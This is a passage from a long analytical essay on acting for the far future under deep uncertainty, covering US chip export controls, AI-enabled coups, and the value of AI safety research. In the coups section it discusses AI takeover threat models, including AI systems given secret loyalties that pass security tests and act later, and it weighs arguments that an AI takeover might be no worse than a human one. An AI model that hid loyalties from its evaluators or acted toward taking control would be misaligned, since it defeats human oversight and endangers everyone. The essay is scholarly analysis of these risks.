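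MacAskill also suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have steered the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into AGI-enforced institutions. The example is hopeful, but it was picked with hindsight, and many other constitutions did not last.

He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction and AI takeover.

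He sees no strong reason to judge whether a human civilisation would be better than an AI one while declining to judge whether American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, since both are judgements about what kind of civilisation will exist. By the same reasoning, someone who feels clueless about the two countries has a reason to doubt her confidence about AI takeover, unless she thinks that human futures resemble one another much more closely than they resemble AI futures. MacAskill replies that human futures probably differ dramatically in value too.

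### Chip controls in late 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. A rule of October 2023 extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China. Chinese firms believed they could still rent time on chips in foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand moved to the countries around China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips.

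In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which rate at about 15,800 units each. The rule also covers chips already abroad, because a data centre that starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs permission too.

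Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States and gives 19 November as the rule's start date.

Nvidia may still sell its older H200 and H20 chips directly to vetted Chinese firms, but not its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). It sold $2.4 billion of the permitted chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

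The policy could easily change again. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the US government approved H200 sales to China only in 2025. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced.

### What the controls have changed

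The effect on trade is the easiest to see. The controls moved chip purchases from China to its neighbours, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". His remark suggests that Chinese firms did not have enough computing power of their own.

It is much harder to know how much computing power China has lost, because some banned chips still reach it. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers while the real servers went to China. The Indian Express reports a study of leading Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on the banned Blackwell chips.

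The effect on the gap between the countries' best models depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold each year, and that the controls leave Chinese developers with 1/*f* of what they would otherwise have had. The controls then set them back by

12 × ln(*f*) / ln(4) months

Losing half their computing power (*f* = 2) would delay them by six months, and losing three quarters would delay them by a year. If smuggling and renting reduced the loss to a third (*f* = 1.5), the delay would be three and a half months.

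On this formula, an American lead of 6 to 12 months, which Amodei sees as the usual limit, would be consistent with China losing between half and three quarters of its computing power. It would be equally consistent with the controls having done nothing and American companies leading because they started earlier or had more money. Chinese developers can also copy methods that others have discovered, which would keep the gap small even if the controls had greatly reduced their computing power. The size of the gap is therefore poor evidence of the controls' effect.

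### Self-sufficiency, racing and conflict

Critics of the controls worry that they push China to develop its own chip industry, which could later make it stronger than if it had kept buying American chips. Whether that matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose the controls raise the chance of an American lead by 10 percentage points if superintelligence arrives within five years, and lower it by 5 points if it arrives later. The controls then raise the overall chance only if early arrival has a probability above one third. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the net rise is 2.5 points.

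The effect on racing is just as open to dispute. A longer lead might let American companies slow down safely, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting one. But a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back may try harder to catch up and may distrust proposals for a joint slowdown. In November 2026, three days after the US government released the new rule, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). So the controls have not ended all cooperation, but the agreement required little of either side, and nobody has described a way to check it.

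Conflict is the most serious possible side effect. China threatened countermeasures against the new rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, and that analysts feared controls on rare earths would return. A trade dispute is far short of war, but a war between two nuclear powers would itself be an existential risk and would probably end cooperation on AI safety.

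### What a lead is worth

Suppose that the controls raise the chance that the better of the two countries leads by 5 percentage points, and that a future it leads is worth 0.2 more than one its rival leads, where a good human future is worth 1. The controls then gain 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Suppose they also raise the risk of AI takeover by 1.5 points, because of racing and lost cooperation, and that a takeover would lose 0.8. That costs 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012, so the net effect is

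0.01 − 0.012 = −0.002

The result is close to zero, and reasonable changes to the inputs can turn it positive. The table gives the net effect for other values, holding the 5 points and the loss of 0.8 fixed. In one case, a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful and so reduces the risk of takeover. In another, the country that the controls help turns out to be slightly the worse of the two.

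| Extra value if the favoured country leads | Takeover risk falls by 1 point | No change in takeover risk | Takeover risk rises by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.017 |
| 0.2 | +0.018 | +0.010 | −0.002 |
| 0.4 | +0.028 | +0.020 | +0.008 |

Under maximality, someone who finds the whole table reasonable may support or oppose the controls. Optimism about AI successors strengthens the case for the controls because it makes their side effect less bad. If an AI takeover would lose only 0.3, the 1.5-point increase in its probability lowers expected value by 0.0045, and the original example comes out at +0.0055.

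Researchers can study the takeover risk in the table, but the extra value of one country's lead is a guess about governments that may not exist in fifty years. Political freedom is a good reason to prefer living under one government over another today. It is relevant to the far future only if it survives the arrival of AGI, which might let a president or a company ignore voters as easily as it would let a party leader ignore dissidents.

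### Seizing power without supporters

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove the need for that cooperation, even in established democracies. They described three ways this could happen and proposed remedies. The last column of the table adds the most obvious way each remedy might do harm.

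| How a small group could seize power | Proposed remedy | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him | Rules for how governments use AI, and critical systems from several independent suppliers | The country adopts military AI more slowly than its rivals |
| The leaders of an AI project build systems with secret loyalties, which pass security tests and act later | Audits that look for hidden loyalties | An auditor leaks or steals the system |
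| A few insiders keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves | Closer government oversight of AI projects, and access for several parties | More people can misuse those abilities, or lose control of them |

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to in 2026 could do some of this auditing, but only if they can examine how the companies train their models and whom those models obey.

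Stopping coups would not guarantee that people stay in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, voting and consumer choice would lose much of their power. Workers would lose influence over an economy that no longer needed them, just as soldiers would lose influence over a ruler who no longer needed them. Competition might make this worse, because companies and countries that kept humans involved would fall behind those that did not.

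### Whether a human dictator would be worse than an AI one

Some safeguards might reduce the risk of a coup but increase the risk of AI takeover, or the reverse. Judging them requires a view about which outcome would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He published this as a rough note and is less confident in it than in finished work.

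He first compares the average AI system with the average person. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. AI companies try to reward their systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a system in training far more closely than society can watch a person. He finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than humans.

But whoever seizes power won't be average. An AI system that takes over is one whose training has failed, and AI values might vary so widely that its values could be very bad. A human who takes over is likely to be unusually narcissistic and ruthless. MacAskill thinks such a person would be more likely than most to do extremely bad things, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are less likely in an AI system.

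How much worse a power-seizing AI would be than the average AI depends on why it seizes power. Davidson thinks the reason has more to do with whether the system respects laws and other people's freedom than with how good its long-term goals are. Suppose that 90% of possible AI systems would create a future worth 0.9, and the other 10% a worthless one. If the bad systems are 20 times as likely to seize power as the good ones, the average future after an AI takeover is worth 0.28. If they are only three times as likely, it is worth 0.68. A human takeover worth 0.5 would be better than the first outcome and worse than the second.

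Davidson gives other reasons on both sides. A dictator might behave better once he is secure, because someone who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. A superintelligent system would be less likely than a human to make a disastrous mistake, such as mishandling a threat, though a human could take its advice. Future systems will probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as software engineering. That training rewards progress more than kindness, so those systems might waste much of the future.

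Davidson's optimism about AI systems, like Barnett's, rests partly on weak evidence from how current systems behave. When *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover on average. The commenter also pointed out that readers were treating Davidson's title as a firmer claim, although it includes the word "might".

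Alignment research that makes AI systems obey whoever controls them could turn some AI takeovers into human takeovers. If a future after AI takeover is worth 0.2 and a future after human takeover is worth 0.1, each such replacement makes the future worse. Any good the research does then comes from the cases where it prevents an AI takeover and power stays widely shared.

### Choosing a winner or preventing one

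Chip controls require a judgement about which country would lead better, while safeguards against coups require only the judgement that control by many people is better than control by a few. Sharing power doesn't automatically raise the expected value of the future, so the second judgement also needs an argument, even if it sounds easier to defend. Suppose that 20% of people would use the universe's resources well and the rest would produce nothing of value. If a dictator chosen at random controlled all the resources, the expected value would be 20% of the maximum. Dividing the resources equally among everyone gives the same result, because a fifth of them would go to good uses.

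Shared power is better if something breaks this tie in its favor. People who seize power may be worse than average, and if they are half as likely to use it well, a dictatorship is worth 0.1. Trade also favors shared power, since groups with different aims can swap resources so that each gets more of what it wants. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a dictator never has to face. None of these reasons depends on knowing which country, party or company has the best values.

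Sharing power also has risks. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports distributed power but notes that the total value could be negative if some groups use their share to create bad things. Several independent powers might also fight a war or be unable to agree on slowing AI down, and a single ruler could prevent both. But if a future under a dictator is worth half as much as one with shared power, sharing power would have to carry an extra 50% risk of losing everything before the dictator became the better choice. Choosing between two countries has no such margin, because the difference in value between them could easily be zero or the reverse of what was expected.

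The remedies could still backfire. Let shared control be worth 1, human takeover *H* and AI takeover *A*. A safeguard that cuts the risk of a coup by *c* and raises the risk of AI takeover by *r* gains

*c* × (1 − *H*) − *r* × (1 − *A*)

Suppose a safeguard lowers the risk of a human coup by 2 percentage points (*c*) and raises the risk of AI takeover by between 0 and 1 point (*r*). Suppose also that the future is worth between 0 and 0.8 after a human coup (*H*) and 0.2 after an AI takeover (*A*), compared with 1 if neither happens. The safeguard's expected gain then runs from −0.004 to +0.02, so it could do harm or good. Giving several parties access to dangerous systems may well be a safeguard of this kind. Audits for secret loyalties probably don't raise the risk of AI takeover, because an auditor who can find a loyalty that someone planted may also find a goal that arose by accident.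 If *r* is zero, the gain is always positive, from +0.004 to +0.02. A human coup could also lead to AI takeover, since the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and would have removed the people who could check them. Preventing coups would then reduce both risks.

These safeguards could also determine whether the chip controls do good. Suppose the future is worth 0.9 if the leading country is democratic after AGI arrives, and 0.5 if it is autocratic. If the United States has an 80% chance of staying democratic and China has a 10% chance of becoming democratic, American leadership is worth 0.28 more than Chinese leadership. With the original example's other figures unchanged, the controls raise the future's expected value by 0.002. If the United States has only a 50% chance of staying democratic, the difference falls to 0.16 and the controls lower the expected value by 0.004.

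## Saving money and doing research for a later decision

Someone who can't tell whether chip controls or a pause would do good could invest her money, pay for research and decide once she knows more. Like the pandemic survivors who might put off settling space, she would be relying on later people to judge better than she can.

Greaves and MacAskill call saving money and doing research for later decisions "meta" options, and use them as a fallback argument. Suppose that, on present evidence, no project aimed at the far future does more good than bednets. If more information would very likely reveal one that does, paying for that information could already be better than buying bednets, as long as later governments or donors act on the results. They argue that to reject this, a critic has to believe that nothing anyone could do now would help and be nearly certain that nothing ever will.

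### What a study is worth

Suppose a project is worth +10 if it is good for the long-run future and −10 if it is bad, and a donor thinks the probability that it is good could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Its expected value then ranges from −4 to +4, so maximality permits her to go ahead or do nothing.

She can also spend 1 on a study that gives the right answer with probability *q*, and go ahead only if the answer is favourable. This is worth

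10 × [*p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)] − 1

where *p* × *q* is the chance that she goes ahead with a good project and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) is the chance that she goes ahead with a bad one.

| Choice | Value if *p* is 30% | Value if *p* is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead now | −4 | +4 |
| Pay for a study that is right 95% of the time | +1.5 | +5.5 |
| Pay for a study that is right 60% of the time | −2 | +2 |

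The 95% study is better than both doing nothing and going ahead for every *p* in her range. Maximality therefore requires her to pay for it, although she still has no idea whether the project is good. After a favourable result from the 60% study, her probabilities would run from 39% to 78%, so she would have paid for the study and still be unable to decide. A study has to be right at least 80% of the time to be worth buying on every probability she finds reasonable.

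The accuracy of a study of the far future is a guess, because researchers can't check it as they would a medical test, by seeing which patients turn out to be ill. If that guess ranges from 60% to 95%, the value of the study ranges from −2 to +5.5.

### Whether later people will know more

Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), in *AMA*), DiGiovanni said he thinks people are clueless mostly because they lack the right theory, and that enough evidence and modelling could in principle fix this. But he considers the bar very high. Skill at forecasting the next few years might not carry over to the far future, even if AI systems made such forecasts much better. If it didn't, a theory would have to be convincing on its own and cover an extremely complicated set of causes. Advanced AI might develop such a theory, or it might fail because some of the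 relevant facts, such as what happens in parts of the universe that can't affect us, are inaccessible.

Ben West, another forum user, doubts that so much remains to be discovered. When he joined the effective altruism movement, people talked a lot about "crucial considerations", meaning arguments that could reverse a whole plan. They have mostly stopped, and the current discussion looks to him like a more precise version of the one in 2016. He admits this may only show that people are bad at looking for new ones. DiGiovanni replies that people often knew about a danger in outline but gave it too little weight until they understood how it would come about.

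West's observation supports acting now more than waiting. If few surprises are left, today's judgements are more reliable than DiGiovanni thinks, and there is less to gain from another decade of research.

DiGiovanni's clearest example of a reversal is about beef. Many people who cared about animals thought it was obviously good to persuade others to eat less of it, until they noticed that people might eat chicken instead, and that it takes many chickens to replace one cow. This is encouraging for research, since somebody found the mistake by thinking about it, but the mistake was about effects that anyone could count within a few years.

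### Money that waits

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a country could set up a fund for the far future, protect its mission in the constitution, and pay out whenever a good enough opportunity appears. Stocks and housing returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future, but still enough to outweigh the risk that a later government misuses the money. Even a 90% chance of misuse over a century comes to only about 2% a year. One precedent is Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. Two centuries later the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively.

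At a return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century. Even with a 90% chance of misuse, the expected amount left for the intended purpose is 13 times the original gift. This assumes that misused money does no harm, but a government that seized the fund might spend it on something harmful. If the misuse came at the end of the century, the fund would on average do more harm than good if a misused dollar did more than a ninth as much harm as a well-spent dollar did good.

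Protecting the mission can also preserve the founders' mistakes. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably have overlooked science, and might have paid to spread Christianity by force. If they had set up a fund to do this and it had kept following their instructions, it would still be paying for it today. Founders who let their successors correct such errors also make it easier for those successors to misuse the money.

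Investment returns can make the eventual effect of the money larger but not more likely to be good, so the case for saving depends on what people learn in the meantime.

### Growing a movement or keeping quiet

DiGiovanni treats saving and research as forms of capacity building, which means putting one's successors in a better position to act. He classifies capacity building by how much it disturbs the rest of the world.

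High-footprint capacity building includes growing a movement, spreading values, and gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI. The usual argument is that the future will go better if more of its powerful people share one's values. This has some historical support. The writer Brian Tomasik thinks that promoting peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection would have been close to the best thing an altruist in 1800 could have done.

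DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but thinks it is weak. Over the past two centuries, the main influences on human welfare were economic, social and biological, and people understand these fairly well. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence or space settlement. He also thinks "influence for our values" covers too many different things, including access to advanced AI, sway over governments and armies, and safety from extinction. Gaining one can mean losing another. For example, helping the United States win the AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but also make AI takeover more likely.

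A movement can also draw attention to what it fears. West recalls someone telling him in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, was doing more harm than good for this reason. DiGiovanni's doubts about the high-footprint options therefore seem justified, and they match the record of AI companies founded for the sake of safety.

Low-footprint capacity building means saving money, making a few connections with people who have very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. DiGiovanni agrees that these could help someone find better projects later, but he thinks they also have possible downsides that nobody can weigh against that benefit. If someone saves money, other people might copy her and fail to fund something urgent. If she studies which interventions are robust, she might persuade herself to pursue one that is worse than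 what she would have done otherwise.

These worries sound far-fetched, and DiGiovanni expects readers to think so. He replies that they seem trivial only because people give special weight to the effects they intend. He is right that an unintended effect can matter as much as an intended one. But his examples show only that saving could backfire, which is also true of everyday actions. Complex cluelessness requires some reason to expect the harm to be systematic, and it is hard to see why one person's private savings would systematically discourage good projects. A large foundation that announced it was holding back its money would be a better example, because other donors would notice.

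### Backfiring research

Friederich gives a more general reason to expect trouble. We can affect the world a hundred years from now only by changing something today and hoping that a chain of causes carries the effect forward. He finds it hard to name anything a medieval peasant could have done to reliably improve life many centuries later. Even today, every link in the chain also affects other things, and those effects can feed back into the result.

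His main example is research into cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Governments would learn from the research that the method is possible and might then use it, which would lower temperatures. But a government that expects a technical fix may do less to cut emissions, so the research could end up making the planet warmer. The particles would also change rainfall. Unlike with bednets, there is no record to check, and even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions. Friederich thinks problems like this are typical of work on existential risk, and that actions without them are surprisingly hard to find.

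The harm in this example comes from other people's reactions to the research, so a private study of which charities to support would avoid most of it. But Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on later governments and donors using the findings, which must therefore be public, and this leaves the research open to Friederich's objection. Private research that guides only its owner mostly avoids the objection but is worth far less.

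Some research is risky even if nobody intends to use it. One participant in the forum discussion mentioned gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while searching for eternal life. They could hardly have foreseen modern war. Such surprises are a greater danger in experiments on AI systems than in studies that only compare existing projects.

Saving money has very few side effects until somebody spends it. The spender then faces all the difficulties Friederich describes, so saving helps only if that person understands them better by then.

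### If there isn't time to wait

Waiting works badly if lock-in comes first, and a fund that needs a century to grow is useless if lock-in comes within a few years. At 5% a year, a dollar saved for ten years becomes $1.63, but a 50% chance that lock-in makes the money worthless before then reduces the expected amount to 81 cents. Someone who already thinks spending now is good should wait only if she expects to learn enough to make each dollar at least 23% more useful.

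The 95% study also loses its clear advantage if there is a 40% chance that the answer comes too late to use. It is then worth between +0.5 and +2.9, which is still better than doing nothing across her whole range. But if *p* is 70%, going ahead now is worth +4. So maximality permits her to pay for the study or to go ahead, but still rules out doing nothing. The study stops being better than going ahead once the chance of a late answer passes about 23%, and stops being clearly better than doing nothing at 60%.

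DiGiovanni claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any option to any other, so showing that research is better than doing nothing refutes him only on that comparison. Someone choosing between research and campaigning for a pause needs to know how those two compare. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against wasting the money, an easy standard to beat, although they doubt that another baseline would change much. Their comparison with bednets counts only the nets' near-term effects.

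He doesn't think this favours doing nothing, because waiting while other people build powerful AI is also a choice with enormous consequences. In 2026 DiGiovanni accepted that if saving or another cautious option can be justified without arbitrary guesses, people should choose it over the more popular interventions.

*The Learning Trap*, an essay written for a competition to find flaws in DiGiovanni's argument, uses simulations to study what agents lose by respecting this kind of ignorance. DiGiovanni takes one of its models to show that agents who explore first and then act on what they have learned do better than agents who stick to what they know. He agrees, provided they have enough time. But nobody knows how much time there is, and he thinks exploring enough could take very long, because finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that could reverse the answer.

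The best reply in favour of waiting is that saving is easy to undo. A donor who keeps her money this year can spend it next year, while a donor who helps to start an AI company can't undo that. The donor who saves can also watch for signs that lock-in is near and stop waiting when they appear. DiGiovanni's best reply is that she would have to recognise the right moment and know what to spend the money on. If lock-in comes within a few years, she will probably have to decide with beliefs not much better than her current ones.

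## A safety research programme valued with ranges instead of single numbers

In most of the cases so far, the sign stayed undetermined because reasonable people could disagree about one or two inputs, such as the value of an AI-controlled future or the harm from losing a lead. DiGiovanni doubts that a better project or better estimates would settle the matter. He argued in a series of essays in 2025, and again in June 2026, that the aim of doing what is best for everyone, at all times and places, gives people no reason to prefer any of their options to any other, though they can still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

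### The three premises

DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises:

1. The normative premise is about what justifies a preference. To prefer one act for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself would give it the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can reason about every possible consequence.
2. The conceptual premise is that if her picture of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect her idealised self to rank the act higher, lower or equal.
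3. The empirical premise is that our picture of the consequences really is that coarse, for any pair of acts.

The normative premise allows a person to rely on a rule of thumb instead of calculating, as long as she can say why following it should lead to better total consequences.

Greaves and MacAskill reject the conceptual premise. They think unawareness is no harder to handle than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that someone who is merely uncertain can say exactly what she is weighing. A gambler can list the six ways a die might land and what each one pays, but nobody can make such a list for the far future. Someone who thinks rational people always have exact credences will also reject this premise. DiGiovanni answers that any exact figure would be arbitrary, since nothing favours it over many others.

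The implications depend on which premise a person rejects. If she rejects the normative premise, she might choose based only on the effects she can assess. If she rejects the conceptual one, she should act on her best guess, but that guess has to include all the strange considerations about aliens and digital minds that most people ignore. If she rejects only the empirical premise, she is claiming that for some real choices we can know whether the overall effect is good or bad.

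### Two forms of unawareness

People are aware of some outcomes only in broad terms. "AI systems take over" could mean that they fill the universe with paperclips, or that they leave humans 1% of the space they settle. Other outcomes haven't occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni puts these into a "catch-all" of every possible world that the known possibilities leave out.

An obvious remedy is to divide the future into finer categories. But ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, and each one is still vague. DiGiovanni's example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose we know three things about the future:

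- It is hard to tell whether an AI system can feel anything.
- Most people want tight control over AI systems, but wouldn't if they saw them as persons.
- Misaligned systems cooperate more with people who treat them well.

We would still have to judge whether preventing cruelty and gaining cooperation outweigh the damage to human control. That depends on things the three facts don't establish, such as how much more the systems would cooperate.

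The catch-all is even harder to assess, because the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may mostly think of reasons why acting would help, while a very cautious person may mostly think of ways it could do harm. What people read and whom they talk to also affect which possibilities they notice. Nobody knows which way these biases point on balance.

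### Expected value as a range

DiGiovanni replaces the usual single expected value with a set of them, which he calculates in four steps:

1. List the broad outcomes, including the catch-all.
2. Divide each outcome into more specific versions.
3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability distributions to represent all the reasonable ways of weighting the versions.
4. Calculate the expected value under every distribution in the set.

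Suppose that, of the two versions of an AI takeover, the paperclip universe is worth 0 and the one that leaves humans 1% of space is worth 0.5. The takeover's expected value is then 0.1 under a distribution that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and 0.4 under one that reverses those probabilities. Someone with no grounds for choosing between the two distributions should keep both.

He then compares acts by maximality, so a project can be better than doing nothing and still not be better than a riskier alternative. If a safe project is worth between +1 and +2, and a risky one between −4 and +6, the safe one is better than doing nothing, but neither project is better than the other.

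Doubt about a risky project can also create doubt about a safe one. Suppose funding the safe project leads another donor to abandon the risky one. On a distribution where the safe project is worth +2 and the risky one +6, the switch loses 4. On a distribution where the risky project is worth −4, the switch gains at least 5. It is then undetermined whether funding the safe project is good overall, although its direct effects are all good. DiGiovanni uses this possibility to help extend the argument to projects with few side effects of their own, but it matters only when there is some reason to expect those projects to displace others.

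### Valuing the programme

DiGiovanni applies this method to a research programme on keeping AI systems under human control. He assumes the future will soon settle into one of four lasting outcomes, and the programme matters only by changing their probabilities. In the first three, the values of the group in charge become permanent and civilisation spreads into space.

| Lasting outcome | Change in its probability due to the programme | Value of the outcome |
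|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI systems take control | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans take control | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans take control | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The programme might inspire other people to work on safety. But it might also speed up AI, make companies complacent, or attract researchers who would have reduced the risk more by doing something else. The outcomes are hard to value because humans and AI systems might differ in how long they reflect before fixing their values, and in how well they cooperate. The "anything else" outcome includes wars that keep everyone on Earth, after which aliens might settle space instead.

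The programme's expected gain is the sum, over the four outcomes, of each outcome's change in probability multiplied by its value. The two cases in the table below differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Contribution, case 1 | Value, case 2 | Contribution, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
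| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

In both cases the programme cuts the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points, as its supporters want, but it does good in the first case and harm in the second. Its net effect changes sign when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, because the gain of 0.010 × 1.42 then equals the 0.0142 lost on the other outcomes.

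This break-even value is about twice the value of the rogue AI future because only half of the two points go to benevolent humans. Most of the rest goes to "anything else", which is worth nothing here. If the rogue AI future were worth 0.3, the break-even value would be 0.62. If it were worth 1, the break-even value would be 2.02, just above DiGiovanni's range for the benevolent future, so the programme would do harm at every value in that range. If "anything else" were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the break-even value in the table would fall from 1.42 to 0.97.

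DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of cases, in which the doubt is about what the programme does:

- Suppose that a rogue AI future is worth 0, benevolent humans 0.6, malevolent humans −0.1 and anything else 0.5. If the programme lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.005, it gains 0.0005. If it raises that probability by 0.005, at the expense of "anything else", it loses 0.0045.
- Suppose instead that the four values are 0.1, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.2, and that the programme always lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.002. If all of that goes to benevolent humans, the gain is 0.0010. If four fifths of it goes to "anything else", there is a loss of 0.0003.

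DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", so the model shows only that, if ranges about this wide are reasonable, the sign of the programme's value is undetermined. Someone who values the rogue AI future between 0 and 0.3 and the benevolent one between 1 and 2 gets a gain of at least 0.0038 from the probability changes in the table.

He replies that she needs a reason for her narrower ranges, and that replacing a vague belief with a more exact guess only adds arbitrariness. This is a good reply to someone who wants to average the ranges, but it is less convincing about how wide they should be. In the question session that Tremlett and DiGiovanni published, he gives no complete test for which distributions belong in the set. He suggests trying to set probabilities as a person with exact credences would, and including every distribution when the choice among them seems arbitrary.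 People will disagree about when a choice seems arbitrary, so they can follow the same advice and reach different conclusions about the programme.

### Values that rise and fall together

DiGiovanni assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the four outcomes are independent. But the values of a future under rogue AI and one under benevolent humans are probably linked. If digital minds can have excellent lives, for example, both futures could be much better than if they can't. The case with a loss of 0.0122 therefore looks odd, because in it the rogue AI future is three and a half times as good as the one under benevolent humans.

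To allow for the link, let the rogue AI future be worth a fraction *k* of the benevolent one, which is worth *B*. With the probability changes in the table, and the other two values as before, the programme gains

(0.010 − 0.020*k*) × *B* − 0.0002

If *k* is 0.4, the gain is positive for every *B* from 0.2 to 2. If *k* is 0.6, it is always negative. Linking the values therefore removes the most extreme result, and the person no longer needs to know how good the future will be in absolute terms. She still has to know whether a rogue AI future would be worth more than about half as much as a benevolent human one, which the evidence about AI successors doesn't settle.

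Even a confident answer to that question would not remove the doubt about side effects. Suppose *k* is 0.4, but the programme backfires, raising the probability of rogue AI by 0.01 and lowering the probabilities of benevolent humans and "anything else" by 0.005 each. The programme then loses 0.001 × *B*. All three changes in probability are within DiGiovanni's ranges.

### Whether reasonable beliefs are this imprecise

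Greaves and MacAskill's claim that no reasonable estimate is as low as 0.001 lives per $100 seems to leave a huge margin for error, since their own lowest figure is 100 lives. However, the margin is much smaller if the work can do harm. Suppose that each $100 either saves 100 lives or, with probability *x*, does equally large harm. The expected number of lives saved is then

(1 − 2*x*) × 100

which falls below 0.001 once *x* is above 49.9995%. On these assumptions, their claim is that no reasonable person could think harm as likely as benefit.

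DiGiovanni's argument is stronger for individual projects. A reasonable person could think that RLHF, or the founding of a particular AI company, was at least as likely to do harm as good. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible for the field as a whole, because side effects as large as the direct benefits would be surprising when most researchers are trying to reduce the risk. But this argument supports only implementation robustness. If a future under AI systems could be better than one under humans, successful work could do harm, and the number of lives it saves would be a misleading measure of its value.

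### Effects that nobody has thought of

Many people assume that unknown effects cancel out. MacAskill and Greaves both say this about the effects an act has by changing who will be born.

This works for simple cluelessness, but DiGiovanni thinks it fails for considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and assumes that the campaign's unknown effects balance exactly. She then learns that it might help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them public sympathy. This could mean that there are more such dangers to find, or that she happened to find the only serious one. She now has reasons to be both more and less pessimistic about the remaining unknowns, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons balanced exactly.

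Robi Rahman replied in the comments that this would be great news, because if new information shows which way our estimates are wrong, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests corrections in different directions, and that the total correction is ambiguous. That answers Rahman, but it doesn't settle how large the unknown effects are.

The question session that Tremlett and DiGiovanni published includes a question about this, posted on behalf of Anthropic's AI system Claude. It uses the example of a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner equally biased towards the other side. DiGiovanni agrees that the probability of each side should be exactly one half, even though the chosen coin could have any bias. He thinks the unknown effects of an act are different, because we can have general reasons to doubt that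 they are symmetric without knowing what any of them are. Claude asked in a follow-up whether those reasons justify only a limited spread of estimates.

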